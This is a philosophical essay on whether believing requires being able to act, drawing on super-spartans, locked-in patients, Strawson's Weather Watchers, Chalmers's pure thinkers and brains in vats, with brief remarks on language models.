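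Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves not to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, and will say so calmly and pleasantly if asked. To meet the objection that their children would still cry, Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the creed. In a final version, he removed the verbal reports too. People now pretend not to know what pain is, although one of them may be thinking that she will scream if it goes on for another minute, and that this would disgrace her family. If the story makes sense, a person's being in pain implies nothing about her behaviour, not even about what she would normally or probably do.

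Putnam argued that examining these people's brains could show whether they were in pain, which a behaviourist might say nobody could ever find out. A spike of electrical activity might have almost any cause, but if a simple code turned their brain waves into coherent English sentences about pain, chance would be a very implausible explanation. The man with ALS who spelled out a request for goulash provided much the same kind of evidence.

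The super-spartans keep still because they believe that showing pain is shameful and want to avoid shame. They act on this belief constantly, so even if their case shows that pain needs no connection with behaviour, it doesn't show the same about belief. Putnam himself remarks that pain produces behaviour only in the context of a person's beliefs, desires and attitudes. Stalnaker could accept the whole story, because his formula already takes these into account.

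Suppose a woman has sworn never to let anyone see that she notices the cold. She believes that the window is open and would like it shut, but she cares more about her oath. Her belief still guides what she does, since she is careful not to glance at the window or pull up the blanket. She could conceal any one belief this way, but not all of them at once, because concealment requires her to act on beliefs about what would give her away. If none of a thinker's beliefs show in any way, she must be unable to act, since self-control alone could not hide them all. A locked-in patient is much closer to this condition than any super-spartan, and Strawson stipulates that his Weather Watchers are in it.

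Belief also seems more closely connected to behaviour than pain is. Block suggests that two people could respond to everything in the same way while having different sensations. But he finds it hard to see how two people's beliefs could differ only in that one believes P and rejects Q while the other believes Q and rejects P, unless there were some possible situation in which they would behave differently. In a footnote he allows an exception, though it is contrived and unlike ordinary beliefs about windows. A man has colour-reversing lenses put in his eyes without knowing it, and then also mixes up the words "red" and "green".

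### A readiness that something blocks

A glass wrapped in packing foam will survive a fall, but it is still fragile. The foam masks its disposition to break. A defender of the action requirement can similarly argue that the patient is still ready to shut the window, but the damage to her brain stem keeps that readiness from showing.

Schwitzgebel gives less drastic examples. In one, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but won't tell anyone, because the sound of his voice would set off a bomb. In another, he has momentarily blacked out. Nobody would take his silence in either case to mean that he doesn't know about the beer.

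Joe's bomb can be defused and he will soon wake up, but nobody can repair the patient's brain stem. This difference in permanence shouldn't matter by itself, since a glass packed in foam forever is as fragile as one packed for a weekend. The location of the obstacle is a bigger problem, because the injury is inside the patient, while the foam is outside the glass. A glass treated so that it bends when it falls is no longer fragile, and a car without an engine is no longer disposed to speed up when the driver presses the pedal. The injury might likewise have removed the patient's readiness to act.

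One can test this by imagining that a surgeon restores the missing connection and changes nothing else. Once she was strong enough, the patient would get up and shut the window. If she had believed it was already shut, she would have stayed in bed after the same operation. Because the operation is the same in both cases, the difference in her behaviour must come from something that was in her beforehand. By contrast, if engineers fitted a stone with motors that shut windows, everything the stone then did would be due to the motors.

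The patient may also have a readiness to act that doesn't depend on imagining surgery. Volunteers given curare could try to grip with a hand that didn't close, and she may be able to try to get up. But this trying happens entirely inside her, so a defender who accepts it as enough has given up the demand for outward action.

Someone paralysed from birth is a harder case. A surgeon would still know what to restore, because there is a normal way for a human brain to connect with the limbs. She would then have to learn to use her limbs, and might need months before she could shut a window. Her belief would make a real difference to how she acts, but the difference would show only after this training.

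If a being's kind has never had any means of acting, there is nothing to restore. An engineer who gave it arms would have to decide which inner states should produce which movements. No natural plan would be violated if she connected its belief that the window was open to an arm that opened the window further, because no such plan exists. She could build the arm so that the being got what it wanted, but she would first have to know what it believed and wanted, and its readiness to act was supposed to explain what believing and wanting were. Masking accounts for the patient, even if her injury is permanent, but it doesn't account for this being.

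### The rest of the belief's work

Another reply makes action a smaller part of belief. In *What is Functionalism?*, Block describes functionalism as the view that a mental state is what it is because of its causal relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents functionalism as more inclusive than the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. That theory seems to deny beliefs to any creature whose brain differs from ours.

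Functionalists have a method for turning this idea into definitions, which they base on another of Ramsey's inventions. They begin with a theory that uses ordinary words for mental states. A very small theory about the window might have four parts:

1. Cold air and traffic noise cause the belief that the window is open.
2. That belief and a dislike of cold cause a wish to have it shut.
3. The belief also causes an expectation that the room will get colder.
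4. The wish causes a walk to the window.

They then replace the words for mental states with letters. A person believes that the window is open if she has states A, B, C and D such that cold air and traffic noise cause A, A and B together cause C, A also causes D, C causes her to walk to the window, and she is in A. Only the air, the noise and the walk connect this definition to the outside world.

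Everything in this definition is true of the patient except the walk. Read strictly, the definition would imply that she lacks the belief and the expectation as well as the wish, because it introduces all the states together. David Lewis, who developed the method, avoided this by counting a set of states that fits the theory closely enough. A realistic theory would have a huge number of parts, most of them about what happens in her head. For example, she infers that the nurse forgot the window and that rain may come in, and she would be surprised to hear a visitor say it was shut. No injury to the brain stem removes these connections, so it makes no difference whether the injury is permanent.

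Losing the ability to act casts more doubt on a patient's wish that the window be shut than on her belief that it is open. Cold air and noise still cause the belief, which helps to make it a belief about the window. A wish depends more on its effects. If she can't move towards the window or away from it, it is less obvious why she counts as wanting it shut rather than dreading that someone will shut it. A functionalist has to point to other effects, such as her relief when she hears the latch or her disappointment when the nurse walks past. A being that had never acted could have the same inner reactions, so this reply could cover it too, but only if functionalism can do without outputs, which are half of what it uses to connect inner states to the outside world.

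The reply also assumes that a single state guides both what a person says and what she does. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, discusses the philosopher Stephen Stich's worry that the mind might keep separate records for speech and action. Something like this happens in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed a snowy scene to one man's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, which controls speech. His left hand picked out a picture of a shovel, and he explained that people use shovels to clean out chicken coops. If ordinary minds also kept separate records, a patient who blinked to report an open window would be giving evidence of only one of them. Owens concludes that when we ascribe beliefs to someone, we are describing her overall pattern of dispositions, not picking out inner states with particular causal roles.

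### What counts as an output

One output in the small theory above was a walk to the window. A functionalist who wants to cover every possible believer has to describe outputs more generally, and Block argues that nobody knows how to do this. He calls a theory chauvinist if it excludes things that have minds, and liberal if it includes things that don't.

If outputs are movements of arms and legs, the theory leaves out the patient and any intelligent creature shaped like a snake. If they are signals in nerve cells, the theory can include her, but it leaves out any thinking machine. One could avoid both problems by calling the outputs "output 1", "output 2" and so on, without specifying what they are, but then any system with the right pattern of causes and effects would have a mind. Block imagines a rich man who takes control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates its credits and debits until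 their pattern matches the one in his head. It seems obvious to Block that the economy would still not believe anything.

He then describes a case very close to that of a locked-in patient. Imagine you are so badly burned that your best way to communicate is to change your EEG in Morse code, thinking an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. Other people might answer with bursts of electricity that make you see long or short afterimages. Your brain is then part of the equipment that carries messages in and out. Functionalists already hold that mental states can take endlessly many physical forms. If mental states can be part of the input and output equipment, then inputs and outputs can also take endlessly many forms, and no physical description will fit all of them and only them. A functionalist also can't describe the output as "trying to shut the window", because trying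 is one of the mental things the theory was meant to define.

When Block wrote this, he could cite only a 1976 newspaper report about people who moved an object through a maze by thinking. The man with ALS who spelled with a tone has since provided a real example. The cells in his cortex that controlled the tone were already firing before surgeons implanted the electrodes. If their activity became an output only when researchers connected it to a loudspeaker, then on a theory that requires outputs, whether he believed that his eye was dry might depend on the equipment in the room, which is hard to accept. If their activity was an output all along, then a brain removed from its body and connected to nothing also has outputs, which end at the cut nerves.

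Block presents this as a challenge that functionalists have yet to meet, and says that it doesn't conclusively refute them. It matters much less for the patient than for the theory, because to decide whether she believes that the window is open, we can count as outputs the commands that human brains normally send to muscles. This description is chauvinist, but that isn't a problem when the question is about one human being, or about an isolated human brain. For an unfamiliar creature that has never had a body, nobody knows where its thinking would stop and its outputs would begin, or whether it would have any outputs.

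### Help from other people's brains

Lewis dealt with unusual individuals differently. *Mad Pain Martian Pain*, by Alter, Howell and Kind, states the puzzle he set himself in 1980. A theory on which pain is physical should allow for pain without its usual causes and effects, and for pain in creatures whose bodies are unlike ours. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who doesn't want to be rid of it. He also imagined a Martian who responds to pain just as we do but has no nerve cells.

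His solution, which *Identifying Pain* quotes, is that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the causal role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because he is human and is in the state that makes most humans groan and pull away, whatever that state does in him. The Martian is in pain because his state plays that role among Martians.

The same reply can also apply to the patient. She is in a state that generally leads cold people to shut the window, and that state counts as the belief even though it no longer leads her to do so. Unlike masking, this reply works equally well for someone paralysed from birth, because she too belongs to a population in which such states lead to action.

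This argument is less secure for belief than for pain. All humans in pain plausibly share a type of brain state. It is much less plausible that everyone who believes that a window is open shares one, since people acquire such beliefs in different ways and their brains may store them differently. If there is no shared state, we cannot identify the patient's belief by comparing her brain state with other people's. We could instead compare it with the state that used to make her get out of bed, but this would not work for someone paralysed from birth.

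It is also odd that whether she believes anything should depend on other people. If an epidemic paralysed almost everyone tomorrow, she would surely not lose her belief because shutting windows had become rare. Lewis could include past generations in the population, which would solve the problem of the epidemic, but her belief would still depend on other people. *Identifying Pain* raises the opposite complaint, that when we say in everyday talk that someone is in pain, we may mean only that they are behaving in a certain way, and in that sense the madman isn't in pain. This seems wrong about pain and clearly wrong about the patient's belief. Her nurse would be mistaken to conclude that she had no view about the window because she lay still.

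Lewis gave several considerations for choosing the right population. It should perhaps be us, since "pain" is our word. It should preferably be one that the individual belongs to and isn't exceptional in, and it should be a natural kind such as a species. For beings that could never act, all of these except the first favour their own kind. No state ever produces behaviour in any of them, so none plays the role of a belief if behaviour is an essential part of that role. Choosing humanity instead would help only if the beings' brains were like ours. Lewis admitted that his theory couldn't attribute pain to a creature that was mad, alien and the only one of its kind, and he denied that such a creature could be in pain. A defender could likewise deny that a species that never acts has beliefs, but that would dismiss the case without explaining it. The choice of population is also far from obvious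 for a language model.

### Readiness to feel and to infer

Schwitzgebel keeps the idea that belief is a matter of dispositions but denies that they all have to be dispositions to behave. Owens points out that a dispositional account of belief is behaviourist only if it counts nothing but behaviour. Even Gilbert Ryle, whom philosophers usually regard as a behaviourist, said that a skater who believes the ice is thin shudders and imagines disasters as well as skating carefully.

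On Schwitzgebel's account, each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it. For the belief that a window is open, some are dispositions to behave, such as shutting the window or complaining about the draught. Others are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding it shut, or to draw conclusions or form new wishes. Having the belief means matching enough of the stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how much is enough can vary with the context.

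The patient matches much of the stereotype. She says to herself that the window is open, worries about the rain, concludes that the nurse must have forgotten to close it, and would feel relieved to hear it close. Physical incapacity excuses her failure to get up. Schwitzgebel considers whether an excuse is simply a circumstance in which one departure from the stereotype gives no reason to expect others. This fits the patient well, since we cannot infer from her stillness whether she would be surprised to find the window closed. But he doubts that the principle adds much to the idea of an exception, and he relies on practised judgement to tell good excuses from bad ones.

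On this account, action still matters when nothing excuses its absence. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel's later defence of his view, contrasts paralysis with an absence of behaviour that nothing explains. A healthy woman might, for example, feel passionately sure that the window is open and hate the cold, yet have no inclination to move or speak, though nothing stops her. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions about her to collapse or diverge, and it is hard to know what to say about her. She and the paralysed patient do equally little, so the difference between them must lie in why they don't act.

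Critics object to the role Schwitzgebel gives to feeling. *AI Wellbeing* notes that most theories allow beliefs without accompanying experience, and that he offers no argument that dispositions to feel explain more than dispositions to infer do alone. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that a person can believe something without being disposed to make the corresponding judgement, so replacing readiness to act with readiness to judge would be a mistake. These objections matter for a being that reasons but might feel nothing. They don't threaten the patient's belief, since she feels, judges and reasons about the window, and Schwitzgebel doesn't require any one of these. Other critics prefer what Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, calls a deep account, on which the belief is whatever underlies and causes these patterns. That cause is probably still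 in place in the patient, because the injury is further down.

Schwitzgebel applies his account to the Weather Watchers, arguing that they have the feelings and inferences of believers and that incapacity excuses their lack of behaviour. "Excuse" may be the wrong word, since nobody of their kind could ever have done otherwise. More importantly, an excuse only stops a lack of behaviour from counting against a belief. The evidence for the belief has to come from feeling and reasoning.

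His account therefore most clearly allows a being that could never act to have beliefs, because it no longer requires readiness to act. Followers of Ramsey and Braithwaite can keep that requirement and still accept the patient's belief about the window. They can say that she would shut it if signals from her brain could reach her limbs, and that this is true because of her present state. They can't say this of a being that has never had limbs or anything else to act with, so they must either deny that it believes anything or accept that belief can exist without readiness to act.

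## Imagined beings that think but could never act

### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described the Weather Watchers, imagined beings that think but could never act. They are rooted to the ground across the surface of a planet and take a profound interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, according to the opening of his description, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018). The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use a version in which the Weather Watchers are plants. According to Atheist Ethicist's *thought experiments on desire* (2018), these plants want sunshine and light rain, and dislike dark clouds and heavy rain.

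Suppose one of them sees dark clouds gathering. It has seen clouds like these before, so it expects heavy rain by afternoon, and it hopes the wind will change. The wind changes and the sky clears, which surprises and pleases it. It hasn't moved all morning, and nobody watching could have told that it had noticed the clouds.

Strawson made the Weather Watchers incapable of behaviour by nature, so nobody can treat them as damaged agents. If an injury had paralysed them, a defender of the action requirement could say what each of them would do if it were healthy. The defender cannot say that here, because even a healthy Weather Watcher does nothing.

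His target was what he calls neobehaviourism. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* (2007) describes this as the assumption, left over from behaviourism and sometimes unacknowledged, that nobody can have a desire without being disposed to act in a publicly observable way. Mental arithmetic isn't publicly observable, so a Weather Watcher that counts the dry days since the last storm is still a counterexample. Philosophers have mostly discussed the case as a problem for theories of desire. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who hold that a desire is a disposition to act, include it among the objections they try to answer. But the case is just as much a problem for theories of belief, since the Weather Watcher that hopes for a change of wind also believes that rain is coming.

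The weather is a good choice of subject because people also have wishes about it that they can do nothing to fulfil. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, adds wishes about the results of spectator sports and a mother's wish that her child apologise without being told to. If she prompts the child, she can no longer get what she wanted.

These everyday wishes still have some connection to action. A woman who wants sun for Saturday checks the forecast and grumbles to her neighbour, and Roughley counts both finding out and talking as typical effects of wanting. Milligan looks for a desire without even these effects. He imagines a man whose friend has a theory about a strange substance on a distant planet. The man wants the theory to be true for his friend's sake, but he has no interest in the planet and no urge to gaze at the night sky. Even so, he would presumably congratulate his friend if someone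 confirmed the theory. Human examples show that a desire need not include a disposition to bring about what one wants, but it's hard to find a human desire with no connection to action at all, and the Weather Watchers are meant to provide an example of one.

### Why masking does not explain them away

A defender of the action requirement can say that paralysis only masks a patient's readiness to act. Milligan agrees that paralysed people keep their dispositions, and suggests that part of their frustration comes from having dispositions that don't lead to action. A Weather Watcher has no such frustration, because it was never going to act. The defender has to say instead that a Weather Watcher would act if it had arms and legs.

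Strawson replies that this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. According to Milligan, Strawson's rule is that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition can't include turning that thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A heap of the same chemicals as his body has no such disposition, although it would applaud if someone first arranged it into a copy of him. Without a limit like this, Milligan could also claim to be disposed to create universes, because he would create them if he became the right sort of god.

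The defender might answer that a heap of chemicals doesn't care about opera until someone assembles it, whereas a Weather Watcher already hopes for sun before it gets arms, and its new movements would express that hope. This is a good answer, but an engineer fitting the arms would still have no natural plan to follow, and the Weather Watcher would have to learn which movements helped it.

Milligan argues that a new belief about which actions would help can't be part of the trigger either. A person who would act if she came to believe that acting would work doesn't yet have the disposition. He treats beliefs about what is desirable similarly. Gandhi might have tried serial murder in the right conditions if he had come to think it desirable, but it would be absurd to say that he was therefore disposed to murder. At most, then, a Weather Watcher has what Strawson calls a disposition to acquire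 dispositions.

According to Milligan, Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998) dismisses this distinction as a quibble. Milligan replies that in ethics we judge a person with murderous dispositions more harshly than someone who might acquire them. The distinction also matters outside ethics. A child who could learn chess isn't yet disposed to castle early, so it would be a mistake to explain anything she does today by that disposition.

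The defender could still weaken the definition and say that believing something means being ready to act on it or being disposed to become ready. That would cover the Weather Watchers, but it would explain belief by a readiness that depends on what the being already believes and wants.

### Whether we lend them our own readiness to act

Perhaps the story seems to make sense only because we fill it in from our own lives. When we imagine watching a storm approach, we also imagine following the clouds with our eyes, hunching our shoulders and wanting to get indoors. If we left all of that out, we might no longer be imagining anyone who hoped for sun.

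Roughley notes that Strawson repeatedly warns functionalists against generalising from "our own case". People may be unable to picture hope without some urge to move, but that could be a fact about human imagination. It doesn't follow that a creature with a different nature couldn't hope. The warning also limits what Strawson can claim. If we can picture Weather Watchers only by giving them our urges without noticing, then being able to picture them easily is poor evidence that they are possible.

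The curare experiments make it somewhat easier to imagine a being that thinks but could never act. Fully paralysed volunteers went on perceiving and worrying, so a person can start with an hour of such paralysis and imagine it lasting a lifetime. But the volunteers had all moved before, and their brains could still send commands to move. The imagined extension removes both the past movement and the ability to send commands, which defenders of the action requirement think are essential.

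A critic therefore has to show that some part of the Weather Watchers story depends on movement, not just say that they are hard to imagine. She might argue, for instance, that a creature can't see a cloud as far away unless it knows what it would be to travel there. Until someone shows such a connection, it seems reasonable to treat the Weather Watchers as possible, though with less confidence than we have about any paralysed patient. Putnam, who had invented the super-spartans, reviewed *Mental Reality* and disagreed with all or most of it, but he considered it a genuine contribution to philosophy.

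### What a being wants if it never chooses

Even if the Weather Watchers are possible, it is unclear what makes it true that one of them wants sun. Stalnaker's account relies on dispositions to act, and a Weather Watcher has none. The hypothesis that it expects rain and hopes for sun therefore fits its behaviour no better than the hypothesis that it expects sun and hopes for rain.

Strawson instead connects desire with feeling, suggesting that a reliable tendency to react with pleasure or displeasure may be enough for wanting something. If the Weather Watcher is glad whenever the sun comes out and disappointed whenever it goes in, it wants sun. Feelings can also distinguish desires that usually go together. On a bright but freezing day, a Weather Watcher that wanted light would be content, while one that wanted warmth would not. Surprise can similarly indicate what a Weather Watcher believes,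 because one that expected rain will be surprised by a dry afternoon.

This is a fairly good answer to the objection, though feelings give less evidence of what a thinker believes than actions do. Ramsey could measure a traveller's confidence by how far the traveller would walk to ask for directions. A Weather Watcher might think rain more likely than hail, but it's hard to see what would make it 80 per cent confident of rain rather than 75. Many human beliefs are no more exact, so this is a reason to credit Weather Watchers with vaguer beliefs rather than none. The answer also assumes that their feelings are already about the weather. If nothing connected a Weather Watcher's gladness to the sun, adding more gladness wouldn't create the connection.

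Roughley accepts Strawson's case against defining desire by action, but thinks Strawson makes the same mistake by defining it by pleasure. He argues that if we can imagine beings that want things without being moved to act, we should also be able to imagine beings that want things without enjoying anything. Strawson has a "sense" that such beings wouldn't really desire, and Roughley complains that Strawson doesn't explain why.

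Roughley also gives an everyday example. Cleaners who knock at an office door may say that they want to empty the bin, although they aren't looking forward to it and haven't been suffering at the thought of a full bin. Emptying it is part of a job they have accepted. A tendency to feel pleasure isn't enough for desire either. There may be experiences, available only near Alpha Centauri, that people would love, but nobody wants them because nobody has any idea of them. Finally, people usually know what they want without watching how they react, which would be hard to explain if wanting were a tendency to feel pleased.

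Roughley, borrowing a proposal from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, suggests that to want something is to have an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case", which sets a standard for how things are to be. Wanting normally has many effects beyond action and pleasure, such as leading people to daydream and making some information stand out. A Weather Watcher that hopes for sun might notice a small gap in the clouds that its neighbour misses, so wanting could guide attention even in a being that never moved.

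But Roughley thinks we can imagine a being without any of these effects. His "Disaffected Weather Watchers" have lost the ability to feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and silently note whether the day meets them, but it makes no difference to them whether it does.

It's doubtful that Disaffected Weather Watchers want anything. Their standards differ from beliefs. A Watcher that believes the day is sunny gives up the belief when it sees rain, but it can keep the standard that the day should be sunny. But an inspector could also compare the weather with a list someone had handed her, without caring whether it matched. Roughley allows that we might not call what is left "wanting" in the everyday sense. Wanting may require at least some effect on a being's feelings or attention, but that is still much less than a readiness to act.

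Belief depends less than desire on what these cases take away. Roughley argues that his Disaffected Weather Watchers must still be able to believe, because they couldn't set a standard for how things are to be without some conception of how things are. He thinks belief arguably doesn't depend on wanting in the same way. If he is right, a being that had stopped wanting anything could still believe that it was raining, and a theory that defines belief and desire only in relation to each other is wrong about how they are related. A follower of Stalnaker will disagree, but he can't show that the Weather Watchers lack beliefs by assuming that belief and desire must be defined together.

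### Only beings with experience

Strawson's story relies heavily on feelings, and he doesn't think a thing without any experience could have a mind. In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of the same book, he defines a mental being as one that has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be it. He takes it as true by definition that only mental beings have mental properties, so only beings with experiences can have them. He also reports a powerful intuition that nothing else can correctly be said to believe, hope or understand anything.

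The condition applies to the believer, not to each belief. Strawson gives the example of Louis, who even in dreamless sleep believes that water is wet. Louis is experiencing nothing, but he still counts as an experiencing being because his brain is in a state that makes experience possible, given the right stimulation.

Strawson supports the condition with examples of simple machines. One has a round hole and a square hole, and round and square pieces drop through into separate boxes. It sorts shapes, as people do, but hardly anyone would say it has a mental ability. He then imagines two machines that answer personal questions, one with kind words and the other with heartless ones. We don't think the first machine is really kind, because there is nobody there to be kind. Strawson suggests that, for the same reason, a machine may not really play chess.

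The condition is awkward to apply to an imagined living creature that sorts shapes using processes almost exactly like those in a human brain but has no experience. Strawson has to say that none of these processes is mental in the creature. If he calls the matching processes in a human being mental, he is treating nearly identical things differently, and if he doesn't, much of what psychologists study isn't mental. He admits that the result may seem unsatisfactory. He also says of the basic idea that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument", so he gives readers who don't share the intuition no reason to change their minds.

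In the same chapter, Strawson defends, without fully committing to it, a stricter view on which only experiences are mental. On this view, the sleeping Louis's brain has no mental content of its own, just as a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet makes no sound on the shelf. He adds that neither the brain's individual history nor its evolution could give it such content. This would count against the view that a brain gets its beliefs from a past of acting. But Strawson allows that Louis's belief about water depends partly on Louis's past acquaintance with water.

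The Weather Watchers have beliefs although they can't act, so someone might cite them to argue that a machine's inability to act doesn't prevent it from having beliefs. But Strawson gave them experience at the outset, and anyone who accepts his condition also needs evidence that the machine has experience. He thought it would be foolish to claim that no machine could ever have experience, though in 1994 he had no doubt that existing machines lacked it.

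She could instead reject the condition that only experiencing beings have beliefs, and still accept that the Weather Watchers have them. But she would then have to retell the story without the experience, leaving a rooted thing whose inner states change as clouds gather and the air pressure falls. A barometer's states change in much the same way, so she would have to explain what makes some of the rooted thing's states beliefs, perhaps by describing how it reasons with them. She couldn't rely on the original story for this, because much of its appeal comes from imagining what it would be like to be a Weather Watcher.

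### The floating man and the arithmetician

A Weather Watcher can see the sky, but Chalmers asks whether a being could think without ever having sensed anything. He finds an early version of the idea in the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, fully formed and floating in empty space. His eyes are covered, no current of air touches him, and his limbs are spread apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that the man would affirm his own existence, though not that of his limbs or anything outside him.

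On a common interpretation, Avicenna used the floating man to show that the self is distinct from the body. Later writers drew a conclusion about psychology, as when Matthew of Aquasparta argued that self-awareness doesn't require knowledge from the senses. Chalmers points out that the floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes and may be able to feel his own body or form mental images. The floating man could also move, so he isn't an example of a being that can't act. But he has no past. Anyone who agrees that he thinks at his first moment has to give up the idea that every thinker must already have acted, unless they appeal to the history of humankind.

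No human being is known to have been a pure thinker. Helen Keller, who is sometimes mentioned as an example, had touch, taste and smell, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no senses at all, not even bodily ones, would never develop the ability to think. His claim about pure thinkers is therefore about what is possible for thinkers in general, not how a human baby would turn out. He notes that Aristotle and Aquinas, who both held that human thought depends on the senses, made an exception for angels.

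Chalmers's own example begins with an artificial system like the one in Robert Sawyer's novel *Wake*, which gradually wakes up and starts to think. To keep things simple, he has the system think only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In the standard proof, it would suppose that it had a complete list of the primes, multiply them and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list, which means the list wasn't complete. None of these steps seems to require seeing or moving anything.

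### From conceivable to possible

Chalmers needs a principle to get from a story that makes sense to the conclusion that the being it describes could exist. He proposes that if something is conceivable on first consideration, it is possible unless there is a defeater. A defeater is a reason to think either that the thing isn't really conceivable or that, in this case, being conceivable doesn't show that it's possible. For example, people could once easily conceive of water without hydrogen, but this turned out to be impossible when chemists discovered that water is partly made of hydrogen.

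Thought might have a hidden nature too. Scientists could discover that every clear case of human thinking involves a certain underlying state, and that this state requires the capacity to sense. They might then say that the arithmetician was only doing something like thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and he argues that a system that schminked would be on a par with one that thought. He also sees no compelling candidate for such a hidden state in current science.

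Chalmers then considers several theories that connect thought with the senses, the environment, tools or the body. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all of them, and only the strong version would rule out a pure thinker. For instance, it's plausible that the concept of red is partly sensory, but much less plausible that the concept of two is. He treats externalism about content and the theory that people's tools can be part of their minds in the same way. The remaining theories say that thought consists partly of bodily processes or motor action. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may have to involve mental action, but finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires the capacity to move a body.

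Chalmers's argument depends on his case against the strong theories. If an enactivist could show that all thought consists partly in movement, the argument would fail, however easy the arithmetician was to imagine. Chalmers says that his quick arguments are far from conclusive. Arithmetic is still an effective example, because a critic defending a strong theory has to find movement or sensation even in the thought that one plus one is two, not just in thoughts about colours or cups.

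### Never having sensed and never having moved

Under the past-directed form of the sensing requirement, a thinker must at some time have been able to sense. Chalmers associates this form with Aquinas and Hume. The present-directed form, which is closer to Aristotle's view, requires a thinker to have a sense now or something like one, such as the visual imagery a person can keep after losing her sight.

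The two forms have different implications for a case in the style of the philosopher Peter Unger. A woman loses all her senses but keeps thinking, using the mental images she has left. Then an exact duplicate of her appears, with the same brain and images but no past. The past-directed form implies that the duplicate can't think, because she has never been able to sense. The present-directed form allows that she can, because she has the same imagery as the original woman. Chalmers notes that some philosophers will deny that the duplicate thinks, while others will find the present-directed form more attractive because of this case.

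A pure thinker is a counterexample to both forms because it lacks imagery as well as a sensory past, so Chalmers doesn't have to choose between them.

One can draw the same distinction for action. The past-action requirement is past-directed, while a present-directed one would demand an ability to act now or something like it, such as being able to imagine moving or to send commands that never reach the muscles. The patients who imagined playing tennis met both requirements. A newly made duplicate of one of them would meet only the present-directed one. A Weather Watcher is a counterexample to both only if it has never acted, has no motor imagery and sends no such commands. Strawson's stipulation that Weather Watchers lack any disposition to behave seems to rule out such commands, and it's hard to see what a creature that had never moved could imagine doing.

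Chalmers says he could also have framed the view he opposes in terms of sensorimotor capacities, to include those who ground thought in motor action, and that his arguments "will still go through just as well". For arithmetic this seems right. A pure thinker by his definition has no inputs or outputs, so it can't act on anything outside itself, and being unable to move doesn't make the proof about primes any harder to follow. But showing that some thought can exist without movement doesn't show that every kind can. A Weather Watcher's belief that rain is coming from the west involves distance and direction, and someone could accept that a pure thinker can do arithmetic while doubting that a creature that never moved could have that belief.

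### What a pure thinker could think

Chalmers sees no obstacle to pure thinkers going beyond arithmetic to think "I think, therefore I am", or to their having concepts such as cause, object, property and truth. They could even speculate about the outside world, for example by supposing that something causes their thoughts. If they could observe those thoughts by introspection, they might develop a small science to explain how one leads to another.

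But a pure thinker would be severely limited. It couldn't fully grasp what red, painful or loud means. It could describe space mathematically, but might not understand it as people who see and touch things do. It couldn't think of an object as "that", because it perceives no objects. It arguably couldn't have the concept of water or of Barack Obama, since it has no connection with either, though it might form a description that happened to fit one of them. Chalmers also thinks that it couldn't fully possess concepts of bodily action such as walking, dancing and singing, or know how to ride a bicycle. Nor could it have the beliefs that Tavalaro had about her daughter.

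Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious, with at least the experience of thinking and reasoning. Such thinkers would meet Strawson's condition without having any sensations. But Chalmers says his argument is also compatible with the view that all experience is sensory, provided that a being with no experience can think, which Strawson's intuition rules out. The two could therefore agree that a conscious arithmetician has beliefs about prime numbers and still disagree about an unconscious one that went through the same steps.

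Language models differ from pure thinkers because they receive and produce text, so Chalmers compares them with an imagined "pure thinker/talker", whose only sense is its ability to take in language. Given enough sentences about Obama, it could plausibly come to think about him, much as people can think about someone they know only from newspapers. It could use the word "red" knowledgeably, but wouldn't fully grasp the colour. Chalmers thinks such beings are possible, and concludes that a lack of other senses doesn't prevent a system from thinking or understanding. He thinks that if actual language models can think at all, those that lack other senses will probably have the same gaps in their concepts.

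## Brains in vats and thinkers without a past

A brain in a vat normally has many inputs and outputs, unlike a pure thinker, which has none. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a computer attached to the brain simulates a whole world, including a body, and each command the brain sends changes the input it receives next.

Suppose the brain in the vat is that of a woman who wants tea. She reaches for a kettle, feels it burn her and pulls back, and the burning stops. She has no body, but the commands her brain sends still change what she feels, and she will be more careful with the kettle tomorrow. A completely locked-in patient can't do this, because she still has a body and sensations but her commands no longer move her.

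Chalmers thinks that such a brain acts, but in the simulated world. That seems right, since the man with ALS who spelled with a tone was also acting when he chose a letter on a computer. The ordinary vat story is therefore not a counterexample to the view that belief requires action. A counterexample would need a brain whose commands have no effect.

### A vat brain whose commands go nowhere

The simplest way is to cut the outgoing cable and leave the incoming one connected. If the woman then tried to turn her head, her view would not change. She would notice at once, as the volunteers under curare did, but she would still believe there was a kettle in front of her.

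Chalmers mentions a stranger arrangement in a note about the relation between mind and body. The simulated body will need a simulated brain, if only because simulated surgeons may open its skull. If the two brains start in matching states and receive the same inputs, they will always send the same commands, barring chance events. The engineers can then let the simulated brain control the body and ignore the real brain's commands. The woman decides to reach for the kettle and sees her hand reach for it, but her decision did not cause the movement.

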